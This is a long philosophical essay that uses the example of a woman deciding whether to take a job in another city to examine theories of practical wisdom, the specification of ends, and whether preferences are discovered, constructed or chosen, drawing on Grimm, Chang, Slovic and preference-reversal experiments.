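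Several critics suspect that people who specify always rely on such further values, whether or not they admit it. Furlan says that Richardson's followers need a method for comparing rival specifications and have not yet fully supplied one. *Principlism's Balancing Act*, a 2020 article on the ethics of Beauchamp and Childress, argues that specifying a principle and weighing it against others both involve appealing to what is good and bad for human beings, and so require a theory of the good.

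*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* shows how making a norm more specific can hide the values behind it. When parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion their child needs, respect for parents' decisions conflicts with protecting the child. Beauchamp specifies the norm about parents so that it requires respecting a refusal of treatment unless the refusal amounts to abuse or neglect or violates the child's rights. If refusing the transfusion counts as neglect, the conflict disappears. But somebody has already decided that the child's life matters more than the parents' authority, and a doctor who looks up the rule will not find the reasoning behind it. The article concludes that it is better to weigh the values openly.

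Ana could do the same thing to herself. If she adopts the end "be there for my family in ways that leave me free to work where I like", working in the other city no longer conflicts with it, but only because she chose words that put her career first.

The objection shows that specifying an end doesn't do away with weighing, but it is less clear that the weights have to come from outside. Ana's may come from other things she cares about, in which case her adviser can still help her without a theory of the human good. The critics are also writing about medicine, where a rule binds doctors and patients who may not share its author's values. If two specifications fit Ana's other ends equally well, and she and her partner could both live with either, she does nobody an injustice by just choosing one. She has a harder problem if she begins to suspect that the ends themselves are bad, because fitting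 them together more neatly will not fix that.

### Finding a way to realise an end without specifying it first

Jagannathan agrees that wise deliberation is more than finding means to ends, but he denies that it consists in specifying ends. He argues this using one of Richardson's own examples, a student named Charlene who has always wanted to be surgeon general. She learns that she could get into medical school only by cheating in organic chemistry, and she refuses to cheat. She reflects that she doesn't want the respect of people who would cheat, notices that she is better at history and philosophy, and decides to aim for a career in law. Richardson regards this as successful deliberation, in which she respecifies a more general end.

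Jagannathan objects that Charlene hasn't decided on any action. She has not signed up for the law school entrance test or changed her courses, and she had made up her mind about cheating before she began to reflect. On his reading of Aristotle, deliberation ends in the choice of an action one can start at once, so Charlene has at most prepared for deliberation.

His other objection is that one end can be a more specific version of another without being a means to it. For Aristotle, people choose a means "for the sake of" the end. Suppose Charlene, who also cares about environmental activism, changes her end from a fulfilling career to a fulfilling career that doesn't take up too much time. The new end is more specific, but it would be strange to say that she wants it for the sake of the old one.

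Jagannathan proposes that deliberation is an open-ended search for a particular action that realises the end, rather than a specification of the end. He takes the idea from Aristotle's comparison of deliberating with solving a problem in geometry. To construct an equilateral triangle on a given line, a geometer draws two circles with the line as their radius, one centred on each end. A point where they cross is the third corner. The geometer has found a figure that is an equilateral triangle, rather than making the idea of one more and more specific. The philosopher Agnes Callard reads the comparison similarly, and adds that the deliberator must hold the end fixed throughout, just as a geometer constructing a square inside a circle must produce a real square and not merely something that looks like one.

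Jagannathan's example from ordinary life is a woman called Marta, whose retired teacher has given her some of his books. She thinks it would be a shame to leave them unread, and wonders whether one would suit her friend Luis, who likes Russian history. A book about Stalin's early life is too full of somebody's notes to make a good present. Another, on the royal hunt, is beautiful inside but its covers are falling apart, so Marta decides to have it rebound and give it to Luis. She acts generously without ever asking herself what generosity requires. Her thoughts about the books, Luis and the damaged covers come one after another, but the idea of giving him the rebound book could equally have come to her all at once.

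Ana could search in the same way. She might start with the lease on her flat, her partner's plan to study part-time next year and the firm's remark that the job could begin in September. She might combine these into an arrangement that she could never have derived from "be there for my family", and see straight away that it would be good enough.

The geometer can check his result because he has an exact definition of an equilateral triangle, but Ana has no such definition of being there. Jagannathan says that Marta can tell from experience whether a present would do. She knows, as a rough generalisation, that a present shouldn't carry too many traces of its previous owner, so she rejects the annotated book. He adds that a person needs wisdom as well as experience, because she will meet situations that her experience doesn't cover. This account describes Marta well, but it also means that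 she already had a fairly specific idea of what makes a good gift. A defender of the specification view can say that she had done much of the specifying in earlier years.

Jagannathan allows that people sometimes specify their ends in the course of a search, so he and Richardson differ mainly over whether specifying ends is the essence of deliberating. The kind of decision matters more to an adviser than this disagreement does. Marta is giving a book to a friend, and if she misjudges it, she can do better next time. Ana is deciding how to live for several years, and her partner has to plan around her decision. Her partner can't plan around Ana's ability to recognise a good arrangement when she sees one, and will want to know what Ana is promising.

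### What the adviser would do

Aristotle observes that we ask others to help us deliberate about important questions because we don't trust ourselves to settle them alone. On the specification view, an adviser helps mainly by suggesting more definite versions of a vague end, which the person can recognise as what she meant or reject.

Ana's adviser could begin with her own words and offer two or three readings of them. "Being there" might mean sharing a home during the week, being dependable at agreed times, or being near enough to notice when something is wrong. He should offer these together, not one at a time. If Ana says none of them is right, he has still learned something, particularly if she can say what is missing.

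The adviser can then look for cases that fit Ana's words but not her end, as Richardson did with the advance directive. Would it count if she were home every evening but always working, or if she called every night from the other city and her partner was content with that? If Ana says "no, that's not what I meant", she has found a fault in the wording, but if she says "no, but I could live with that", the adviser should ask whether she is now describing a different end. She may be about to give up part of what she wanted and call it a clarification.

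It would also help Ana to write down why she settled on that interpretation. A year later, she might remember that she promised to be home four evenings a week but forget that she did so to be near her father while he was unwell. If he has since recovered or moved in with her, she will need to know the reason to decide what to change.

Jagannathan's alternative suggests another way to begin, which may suit someone who makes no progress with definitions. The adviser could describe a few complete arrangements, with the days, the trains and the rent worked out, and ask Ana which of them she would call being there for her family. If she accepts one and refuses another that differs only in where she sleeps on Tuesdays, he learns something about her end that she might not have been able to put into words.

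## The view that wisdom includes knowing what is worth valuing

Ana may suspect that she cares too much about prestige. An adviser who thinks that wisdom only serves her ends can show her how pursuing prestige gets in the way of other things she values. An adviser who helps her specify her ends can ask what kind of prestige she has in mind. She might still want to know whether prestige deserves so much of her attention. On the knowledge view, a wise adviser could tell her something about that, because wisdom includes knowing what is worth valuing.

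### Three kinds of knowledge

The philosopher Stephen Grimm, in *Wisdom* (2014), argues that being wise consists in knowing how to live well. He thinks this requires at least three kinds of knowledge:

1. knowledge of what is good or important for well-being;
2. knowledge of where one stands in relation to it;
3. knowledge of a strategy for obtaining it.

He means this to describe people who are becoming wise, not perfect sages, who may never have existed. Wisdom of this kind comes in degrees, so Ana can become wiser by learning in more detail what matters or by finding better strategies.

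People often learn what matters by finding out what things are like. In one of Grimm's examples, a man thinks losing his job would be among the worst things that could happen to him. Then he loses it, struggles through, and sees that losing his friends, health or integrity would have been much worse. If Ana moves and spends her weekday evenings alone, she will learn something about the value of company that she could not have learned by thinking about the phrase "a shared life". A colleague who once made a similar move could give her some evidence beforehand. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from experience, as a man probably does if he decides after a bad break-up never to trust anyone again.

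Grimm argues that wisdom requires knowing what matters by considering how people choose their advisers. When we want advice about life, we go to people who seem to have the right priorities and can see what these require in our situation, not to people who seem to overvalue some things and undervalue others. If we decide that someone is mistaken about what matters, we stop thinking of them as wise.

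A defender of the means view could explain this differently. Ana would avoid an adviser who cares only about money because he would be bad at helping her live by *her* values, and she needn't believe that his are mistaken. But this explanation does not fit her doubt about prestige. An adviser who loved prestige as much as she does would understand her well, yet she would not ask him, because she wants someone whose priorities are better than hers. The defender can still reply, as Tiberius might, that "better" only means closer to what Ana would endorse on reflection. The argument from advice therefore shows that people treat some priorities as mistaken, but it leaves open what makes them mistaken.

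Grimm says his account presumably entails that there are objective facts about well-being. He thinks this may explain why philosophers have sometimes lost interest in wisdom, for example in the era of logical positivism, when many of them denied that value judgements state facts. He admits that testing this would take serious historical work.

Grimm illustrates the second kind of knowledge with a husband called Smith, who correctly believes that a loving, respectful marriage is important to his well-being but wrongly believes that he has one. Smith's selfishness has been damaging the marriage for years, but he doesn't realise this, so he does nothing about it. Grimm thinks we would call him a fool. Ana would be in Smith's position if she turned the job down to keep her evenings with her partner, without noticing that they now spend most of those evenings in separate rooms. An adviser who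 accepted her description of the relationship would be helping her protect something she no longer had.

The third kind matters because a person could know what is important, and know that she lacks it, but not know how to get closer to it, and then nobody would go to her for advice. Traditions of wisdom usually include strategies for this. The Stoics, for example, thought tranquillity was central to a good life. They advised people not to desire things they cannot control, and to practise by reminding themselves that health, reputation and loved ones do not last.

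Not every useful strategy makes a person wiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wisdom gives the example of knowing how to open an emergency airway by puncturing someone's neck. This may matter enormously to the person who can't breathe, but it would be odd to call a doctor wiser for knowing it. Restricting wisdom to general knowledge about how to live would exclude such knowledge, but a wise adviser would then have less to tell Ana about her own case.

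On this account, a swindler who befriends lonely people for their savings lacks wisdom if he doesn't know how much friendship matters. But he may know this and still prefer the money. Grimm suggests that a wise person must also act on what she knows. He leaves open whether this requires adding a condition to his account, because he is unsure whether anyone could have all three kinds of knowledge and fail to apply them.

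The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb thinks that someone could be wise without living well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a man so depressed that he only wants to stay in his room, but who knows how to live well and gives good advice. Whitcomb would take the advice and call the man wise. He also thinks that a deeply evil person could be wise. Ana might benefit as much from the depressed man's advice as from a happier man's. She would have to be more careful with an evil adviser, because he might know what was good for her and tell her something else.

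### A theory that does not say what matters

Grimm holds that wise people know what is important for well-being, but he doesn't say what that is. He calls his theory *partially articulated* for this reason. A *fully articulated* theory would also specify what is important. He compares his theory with reliabilism, the theory that a belief must come from a reliable process to count as knowledge. A reliabilist can leave it to others to find out which processes are reliable, and Grimm likewise leaves it to people wiser than himself to work out what a good life contains.

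This distinction matters because the claim that wisdom does not specify our values could be about either the theory of wisdom or wise people. Someone can define a good doctor without listing any treatments, even though a good doctor has to know some. Similarly, if Grimm is right, a philosopher could tell Ana what wisdom is without taking any view on careers or relationships, but a wise adviser would have to know something about what each is worth.

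Nozick's list of what a wise person needs to know leaves the same gap, since it includes "the ultimate goal, if there is one" without saying what that might be. Most of the list fits under Grimm's three headings, but it makes explicit some things that the headings can obscure, such as knowing when a goal has been sufficiently achieved. If Ana already earns enough to feel secure, knowing that security is important won't help her much unless she also knows that she can stop pursuing it.

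According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheng-hung Tsai's account of wisdom is structured like Grimm's but adds a theory of well-being, on which living well consists in, or at least depends on, the overall success of a person's attitudes. This makes his account more informative but also easier to reject, since anyone with a different theory of well-being will think that Tsai's wise person believes something false. The encyclopedia also questions whether wise people, whose backgrounds and educations vary widely, all need a worked-out theory of well-being.

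Grimm also leaves open *whose* well-being a wise person has to understand. He quotes the primatologist Jane Goodall, who sees wisdom in the way indigenous people consider how a major decision will affect people seven generations later. If wisdom requires concern for others, an adviser could know exactly what would make Ana's life go well and still not be wise, because he had never considered how her move would affect her partner.

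### Whether a wise person can be wrong

On Grimm's account, wisdom requires knowledge, and nobody can know something false. A person who is mistaken about what matters is therefore to that extent not wise, however carefully she has thought about it. The philosopher Sharon Ryan considers this too demanding. In a passage Grimm quotes, she points out that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy had good reasons for his beliefs about the solar system, although most of them were false. If such bad luck ruled out wisdom, hardly anyone who lived long ago would count as wise. Ryan therefore replaces knowledge with justified belief. On her view, a wise person has well-justified beliefs about how to live and about a wide range of academic subjects, but these beliefs need not all be true. She thinks even someone trapped in a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*, could be wise.

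Grimm replies that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, which have little to do with living well, and may still have known where he stood with regard to friendship and virtue. Confucius in the Matrix would be worse off. He would still know that friendship matters, but he would believe that he had friends when he had only computer code, which is Smith's mistake on a much larger scale. Grimm thinks we are tempted both to call this Confucius wise and to deny it. Grimm can explain why, since Confucius would have only some of the knowledge that wisdom requires, whereas Ryan has to say that Confucius is simply wise.

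In both cases the mistakes concern something other than what is worth valuing. Suppose instead that Ana's grandmother grew up among people who all believed that a woman's career counts for little beside her husband's. She thought about this as carefully as she could, and came to agree. If her belief was justified but false, Sharon Ryan could still call her wise, whereas Grimm would have to say she was not wise about this. Ana might respect her for thinking honestly and still not want her advice about the job, because Ana wants an adviser who is right. Another philosopher, Shane Ryan, requires understanding rather than knowledge for wisdom, partly because someone who had merely taken another person's word about how to live would make a poor adviser.

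O'Grady (2018), in *Grimm Wisdom*, describes a case where the mistake would be about the good life itself. He starts from a survey that Grimm uses as evidence of what people mean by wisdom. In it, North Americans named moral and spiritual leaders, including Jesus and the Buddha, as examples of wise people, and mostly scientists, inventors and politicians as examples of intelligent people. O'Grady thinks a theory of wisdom should therefore count both Jesus and the Buddha as wise.

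But on the usual interpretations, Jesus and the Buddha taught incompatible things. Jesus taught that people have lasting selves and live well by coming into the right relationship with God. The Buddha denied that there is a self or a God, and taught that people live well by losing their egos and following the eightfold path. They therefore disagreed about what is good for people, where people stand in relation to it, and how to attain it. If wisdom requires knowledge of all three, at most one of them was wise.

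Grimm could accept this result, but O'Grady thinks Grimm would rather avoid it, because he wants a theory that is compatible with different ideas of well-being. O'Grady considers several ways to reconcile the two teachers and rejects them all. If "heaven" and "nirvana" were names for the same thing, most Christians and Buddhists would be wrong about what they themselves believe. If religious statements only expressed attitudes, they could not be true, so nobody could know them. If each doctrine were only "true for" the people who hold it, Christians and Buddhists would have nothing to disagree about. But some people convert from one religion to the other because they come to think they were mistaken.

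The two teachers may use the same methods for different reasons. Christians and Buddhists both fast, for example, but O'Grady says the Christian does it to mortify the flesh and the Buddhist to sharpen concentration.

O'Grady's own solution is that words such as "God", "self" and "well-being" get part of their meaning from the practices, emotions and values of the people who use them. People with different ways of life are still talking about the same reality, and they can still argue and make mistakes. But we can't tell whether someone has good enough grounds for a claim about how to live without considering the way of life it comes from. O'Grady prefers to call this "contextualism" rather than "relativism", and thinks it allows Jesus, Confucius and the Buddha all to be wise.

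It isn't clear that this solution works. If a way of life affects only which grounds for a belief are good enough, both teachers may have justified beliefs, but that meets Sharon Ryan's condition and not Grimm's. If it also affects what their claims mean, both may be right, but only because they disagree less than their followers suppose. O'Grady made the same complaint about treating heaven and nirvana as the same thing.

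Grimm thinks people can be wise to different degrees, so he could reply more modestly that both teachers might know that greed makes people miserable and compassion makes a life better, even if one of them is wrong about God. O'Grady would probably answer that compassion, like fasting, means something different in each religion. But a person can know that compassion is good and be wrong about why it is good.

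Ana could face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a devout aunt tells her that nothing matters more than the people she has promised to share her life with, while an old teacher tells her that people owe it to themselves to use their talents. Both have lived admirably by their own standards, and each may have good reasons within their own way of life. Ana doesn't fully share either way of life, so she has to decide how much weight to give each person's advice.

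### Measuring wisdom without saying what matters

Psychologists who study wisdom need a way to measure it. If wisdom includes knowing what is worth valuing, it seems they must first decide what is worth valuing. The most prominent recent attempt to define wisdom for psychology has a much more modest aim. In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to resolve their disagreements, guided by a survey of others in the field. Igor Grossmann and his colleagues described the result, the *common wisdom model*, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020).

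In this model, wisdom is morally grounded metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) applied to reasoning and problem-solving. One component, perspectival metacognition, includes considering and balancing several points of view, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and adapting to the context. The other, moral aspirations, includes aiming to balance one's own interests with other people's and feeling part of a shared humanity. Ana would show perspectival metacognition if she imagined the move from her partner's side and admitted that she can't predict how she will feel about the work in five years.

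Swartwood, in *Can we measure practical wisdom?* (2020), criticises earlier measures of wisdom, including Grossmann's, and much of what he says also applies to the common model. He begins with chess, where researchers can rate players by the games they win and then test which other abilities go with playing well. A player's rating correlates well with choosing the best move in a given position, but at best weakly with performance on memory tasks. Researchers could discover this only because there is a clear way to tell who has won.

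Swartwood then imagines a game called Mess, which uses the same board and pieces as chess. Players win at Mess by making moves that fit together into a coherent and beautiful strategy, and people disagree widely about which strategies are better. Nobody could find out whether a good memory helps people play Mess well, because nobody could reliably identify the good players.

Measuring skill can be difficult even when people agree more about what counts as success. In a large American study of teaching, trained observers watched videos of lessons and rated the teachers on good practices such as managing time and giving useful feedback. These ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the students learned. One explanation is that the same action can have opposite effects on different students, since a critical remark may make one think harder and discourage another.

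Swartwood thinks that living well resembles Mess in that some decisions about how to live are better than others, but no set of rules identifies all the better ones. One of his examples, which is close to Ana's, is whether to take a rewarding job when the commute would reduce one's time with family. A measure of wise reasoning can record that Ana considered her partner's point of view and looked for a compromise, but it contains no standard for judging whether she gave that point of view the weight it deserved or whether a compromise was worth seeking.

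Good habits of reasoning can also lead to a terrible decision. Huckleberry Finn might consider many people's opinions on whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and conclude that he should because Jim is someone's property. Swartwood makes a similar criticism of the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, an older measure that asked people what to consider if a 15-year-old girl wants to marry immediately. One highly rated answer mentioned that she might be terminally ill or live in another culture. Swartwood points out that a clever, hard-working anthropology student could say this without being good at deciding what to do.

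Swartwood accepts that open-mindedness and humility are probably necessary for wisdom, but he thinks they are not enough, just as knowing the rules of chess is not enough to play it well. He recommends that researchers keep studying wisdom but stop trying to measure it. Psychologists have generally not taken that advice. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate describe a shift in their field from rare wise individuals and desired outcomes to the processes that support sound judgement under uncertainty. This makes it easier to study wisdom without agreeing about what matters, but it does not provide the test of success that Swartwood thinks a measure needs.

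Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* that the moral aspirations part of the common model has too little content to provide that test. People can balance their interests with other people's out of a sense of justice, out of loyalty to a group, by insisting on legal rights or by trading favours, and these are morally very different. If Ana's adviser tells her to balance her interests with her partner's, she could claim to have done so whether she goes, stays, or goes for two years and then comes back.

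Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, also complain that the definition of moral aspirations is vague. The researchers behind the model disagree about it too. According to Kristjánsson and colleagues, Monika Ardelt wanted more emphasis on compassionate love, another doubted that wisdom needs any moral grounding, and Grossmann acknowledged that this part of the model was underspecified. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*, replied to their critics and set out to clarify what morality means for wisdom, but Kristjánsson and colleagues find that the reply only refers back to the original description.

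Kristjánsson and colleagues propose their own model, based on Aristotle. In this model, a practically wise person notices what is morally important in a situation, resolves conflicts between virtues, and brings her emotions into line with reason. To do this, she draws on a "blueprint", her general understanding of what matters in a flourishing life. They believe there are moral facts and that a blueprint can therefore be right or wrong.

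But Kristjánsson and colleagues say little about what a correct blueprint contains, apart from the virtues. When they first tested their measure of practical wisdom, they compared people's scores with a separate assessment of prosociality, or behaviour that benefits others, as a stand-in for moral behaviour. The scores were related, but in the same article they insist that prosocial and moral behaviour are different. Someone can do good by following another person's lead without thinking, and justified anger can be moral even if it upsets and alienates people. Their test therefore leaves them open to Swartwood's objection as well.

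Grimm can avoid saying what matters because he isn't scoring anyone. A psychologist who wants to say that Ana decided wisely, or that one adviser is wiser than another, has to say at least something about what matters. Knowledge of what matters would be harder to check than knowledge of one's circumstances. To find out whether Smith knows the state of his marriage, a psychologist could start by asking his wife. It is much less clear whom to ask how much a marriage is worth compared with a career.

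## Are values found, made or chosen?

If we ask Ana how much her relationship matters to her compared with her career, it isn't obvious what she is doing when she answers. She might be reporting something that was already true of her, or forming an answer in response to the question. She might be deciding on the spot to put her partner first. She might also be guessing at something she will learn only after a few more years.

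The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), borrows a story about three baseball umpires from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are, so both think each pitch is already a ball or a strike before they call it. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks people similarly form many of the preferences they report to researchers only when asked.

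### Preferences found through practice

The economist Charles Plott thinks people have preferences to find, but may need practice to find them. He calls this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Someone who faces an unfamiliar choice may act on impulse or attend to the wrong things, because she does not yet know what she wants. If she makes similar choices repeatedly, sees what comes of them and has something at stake, her choices become more consistent. Plott thinks this is because she is learning about her own preferences, much as she learns about her surroundings.

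This idea appeals to economists partly because it protects the theory of rational choice. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott admits that direct tests can reject the theory, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason for someone who predicts prices to keep the theory, but it doesn't give Ana any reason to believe she has a hidden ranking of the two cities.

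If Plott is right, Ana's adviser should act like a coach. The adviser would have her spend a trial week at the firm and live with the consequences of some smaller choices, and would expect her early answers to be confused. Two good advisers who began with different questions should eventually lead her to the same ranking. But Ana will probably move to the other city once or not at all, whereas a trader in an experimental market can make the same kind of choice thirty times in an afternoon.

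### Preferences made when somebody asks

Slovic doubts that people read their preferences off a "master list" when they face important and unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, careers and homes. They work out a preference on the spot, perhaps by relying on whichever consideration stands out most or by ignoring differences that seem small. They may also bring in new considerations to support the option they already favour. If Ana is leaning towards the job, she may start to care that the other city has better hospitals.

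This doesn't mean that she starts with nothing. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who often worked with Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes a range of assumptions that researchers make about the people they question. At one end, people already have a value for anything they might be asked about, so the researcher need only ask clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. Between the two, people have firm views about parts of a question but not about the whole. A researcher who assumes that people's values are more settled than they are will read too much into an improvised answer. The opposite mistake may lead a researcher to dismiss a settled conviction.

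In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) start from one extreme, where people have only basic values. They argue that nobody can know in advance what she wants in every situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. People doing this look for cues in a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative", and an adviser's question is one of those cues. The paper therefore defends the view that preferences are made, but it assumes that people already have some values to make them from.

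An earlier chapter on the same problem, *Knowing What You Want* (1988), lists mistakes a questioner can make with someone who does not know what she wants. He can confuse her, hint at a correct answer, or make her views look clearer and more coherent than they are. Ana's adviser would make the last mistake if he asked her to score her relationship out of ten, wrote down 8.5, and began to calculate with it.

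On this view, an adviser cannot avoid influencing a client by staying neutral, so he has to influence her well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, discuss surveys that ask people how much they would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands. They want survey designers to be architects who build a defensible expression of people's values, not archaeologists who uncover one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extend the comparison with a "building code" of guidelines. Slovic also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors who inform patients and then leave the choice to them are still helping to form the patients' preferences, if those preferences take shape during the conversation. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple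 rules for it.

Slovic and his colleagues would expect two advisers who used different methods to get different answers from Ana, even if neither made a mistake.

### Values chosen where reasons run out

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks more information would not settle every hard choice, because some options are *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose Ana knows everything relevant about the job and still can't say whether going is better or worse than staying. If the options were exactly equal, a small bonus from the firm would make going better. She may find that the bonus doesn't settle the choice, in which case the options were not equal.

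Many philosophers would infer that Ana can't compare them at all. Chang disagrees. If the firm had offered a dull, badly paid job, Ana could easily have said it was worse than staying. The firm could then have improved that job a little at a time until it became the one she has been offered. It would be strange if one small improvement made the two options incomparable. Chang concludes that the actual offer is also comparable with staying, although neither is better and they are not equal.

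When options are on a par, the reasons the world gives Ana don't settle her choice, but Chang thinks she can create a new reason by committing herself. If she commits to her relationship, she gives it a special claim on her, and so has a reason to stay that she did not have before. She could also drift, for instance by letting the firm's deadline pass, and end up in the same city without having made herself someone who stays for that reason.

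Chang holds that people can create reasons by an act of will only when their other reasons do not already decide the matter. Without this limit, a person might be able to create reasons to do anything. Ana, for example, could not give herself good reason to count blades of grass by committing to it. But Ana also has to know that her other reasons leave the choice open. If she has forgotten to ask about the hours, she needs to call the firm rather than commit herself.

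On Chang's view, an adviser can do less at the end of the conversation than at the beginning. He can help Ana gather reasons and notice when more analysis has stopped helping, and he can ask which life she could stand behind, but he can't commit for her. He should expect her answers to waver until she commits and to hold steady afterwards, even though she has discovered no new facts about the job.

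When Ana commits herself, she knows what she is doing and can take responsibility for it. A defender of made preferences might say that she has just constructed a preference, but this differs from being pushed towards an answer by the wording of a question. She usually doesn't notice that push, and she may think she has reported a preference she already had.

### Values people grow into

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who act for the sake of values they do not yet fully have. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. For now the music puts her to sleep, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She can't fully say what is good about the music, because that is what she is taking the class to learn. Callard calls her reason *proleptic*, meaning that it rests on a grasp of the value that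 she knows is partial.

Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition. An ambitious person pursues something whose value she already understands, such as money. If Ana wants the job for the salary, she is ambitious. If she wants it because she has glimpsed something in the work and hopes to become someone who really cares about it, she is aspiring. In that case, she will not learn how much the work will be worth to her from any exercise that measures her present values.

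L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), gives a more worrying reason for the same conclusion. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned from any description, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Paul argues that a woman can't know beforehand what this will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value to compare with that of remaining childless. She also can't simply consult her preferences, because the child may change them. Paul suggests she could instead decide whether she wants to find out who she would become.

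The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replies that people can learn from others' testimony that a life would probably be good for them, even if they can't imagine it. Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone who does not know how much she will value an outcome can assign probabilities to the possibilities, as she would with any other uncertainty. Paul answers that evidence about other parents does not tell a woman what parenthood would be like *for her*, and that choosing by statistics means giving up deciding from her own point of view. How much other people's experience helps depends largely on how unfamiliar the choice is. Ana has changed jobs and lived in cities before, so a colleague's report should help her. Her choice would be closer to Paul's example if taking the job also meant deciding whether to have a child.

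Callard objects that Paul makes a long process look like a single decision. People often become parents after years of spending time with other people's children and gradually learning what they would be taking on. If so, Ana does not have to judge the value of a whole new life before living any of it. She can grow into part of it, correct her idea of it, and then continue.

An adviser who agreed with Callard would act partly as a teacher, or send Ana to someone who already loves the work. He would expect her answers to move in one direction, with later answers correcting earlier ones. Plott would expect a similar change, but he would say that Ana was discovering a preference she had at the start.

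### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence that preferences are made comes from experiments on gambling. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic guessed that people mostly attend to the odds when they choose between two bets, but to the size of the prize when they put a price on each. To test this, they paired bets offering a high chance of a modest win with bets offering a low chance of a large one. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Nearly three-quarters of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

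The two psychologists repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets that Slovic describes, the safer one offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

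Plott and David Grether tried to make these reversals disappear. They listed 13 possible faults in the psychologists' work, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They then ran experiments designed to remove the faults, but to their surprise the reversals persisted. Other economists later eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, learned the results and were heavily penalized for inconsistency.

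Plott's hypothesis fits the later experiments well. But someone who loses money each time she contradicts herself will learn to stop, whether or not she has discovered which of her two answers was right. To show that the traders found something, researchers would have to show that people who started with different answers would have reached the same one whichever way the market pushed them. Nobody can offer Ana such a market, so her adviser will hear the kind of answer people give before they have practised. The 1971 results suggest that this answer will depend on his question.

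People sometimes choose a safer bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether these reversals come from circular preferences or from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. In most of the rest, people had priced the long shot too high relative to their own choices. Naming a price in dollars seems to draw people's attention to payoffs stated in dollars. In another experiment, replacing some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas reduced the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%.

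Similar effects appear when people weigh two things they care about, as Ana does, rather than two bets. Tversky and his colleagues described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Others received the same problem with one figure missing, and filled it in so that the programmes seemed equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people who have to choose look for a good reason and find one in the more important consideration, while people who have to balance numbers attend more to the numbers.

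If Ana's adviser asks "which would you choose?", she may therefore give more weight to her relationship, which seems the nobler consideration. If he asks how much extra salary would make up for living apart, she may give more weight to the salary. She could answer both questions honestly and still favour opposite plans.

### Why unstable prices do not show unstable values

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an irrelevant number can influence how much people are willing to pay for something. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard,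 compared with $16 for the 20% with the lowest.

Still, over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper computer accessory, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. The three researchers called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*, because an accident fixes the first price and people then price other things sensibly in relation to it. The size of the effect is in doubt, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) used the same kind of manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries.

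An older experiment more clearly separates a person's values from the prices she puts on them. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, as Gregory and colleagues describe, asked people how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes would be. One group compared each death with a loss of $1,000,000 and another with a loss of $10,000, and both answered with a multiplier, such as "twice as serious" or "half as serious". The two groups' multipliers were almost the same, though the second group's should have been a hundred times larger if people had held a dollar value in mind for each kind of death. For a death caused by alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94 (1 is the maximum).

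Changing the wording of a question hardly affected the order and spacing of people's concerns, but it could change the dollar value they put on an alcohol-related death a hundredfold. The dollar values alone would have wrongly suggested that their concern had changed as much. Gregory and his colleagues infer that people can hold strong values that they have never put in terms of money. People know the price of groceries because they buy them every week, but they have much less practice with the price of a house and none with the price of a clean lake.

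Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that people have attitudes rather than preferences in the economist's sense. These attitudes are more or less favourable and more or less intense, and people express them in dollars when a survey gives them no other way. This makes other odd survey results less surprising. Toronto residents said they would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in one small area of Ontario as in all of its lakes. In another survey, 35% of people refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air, or said they would pay nothing, although they strongly supported cleaner air on other scales.

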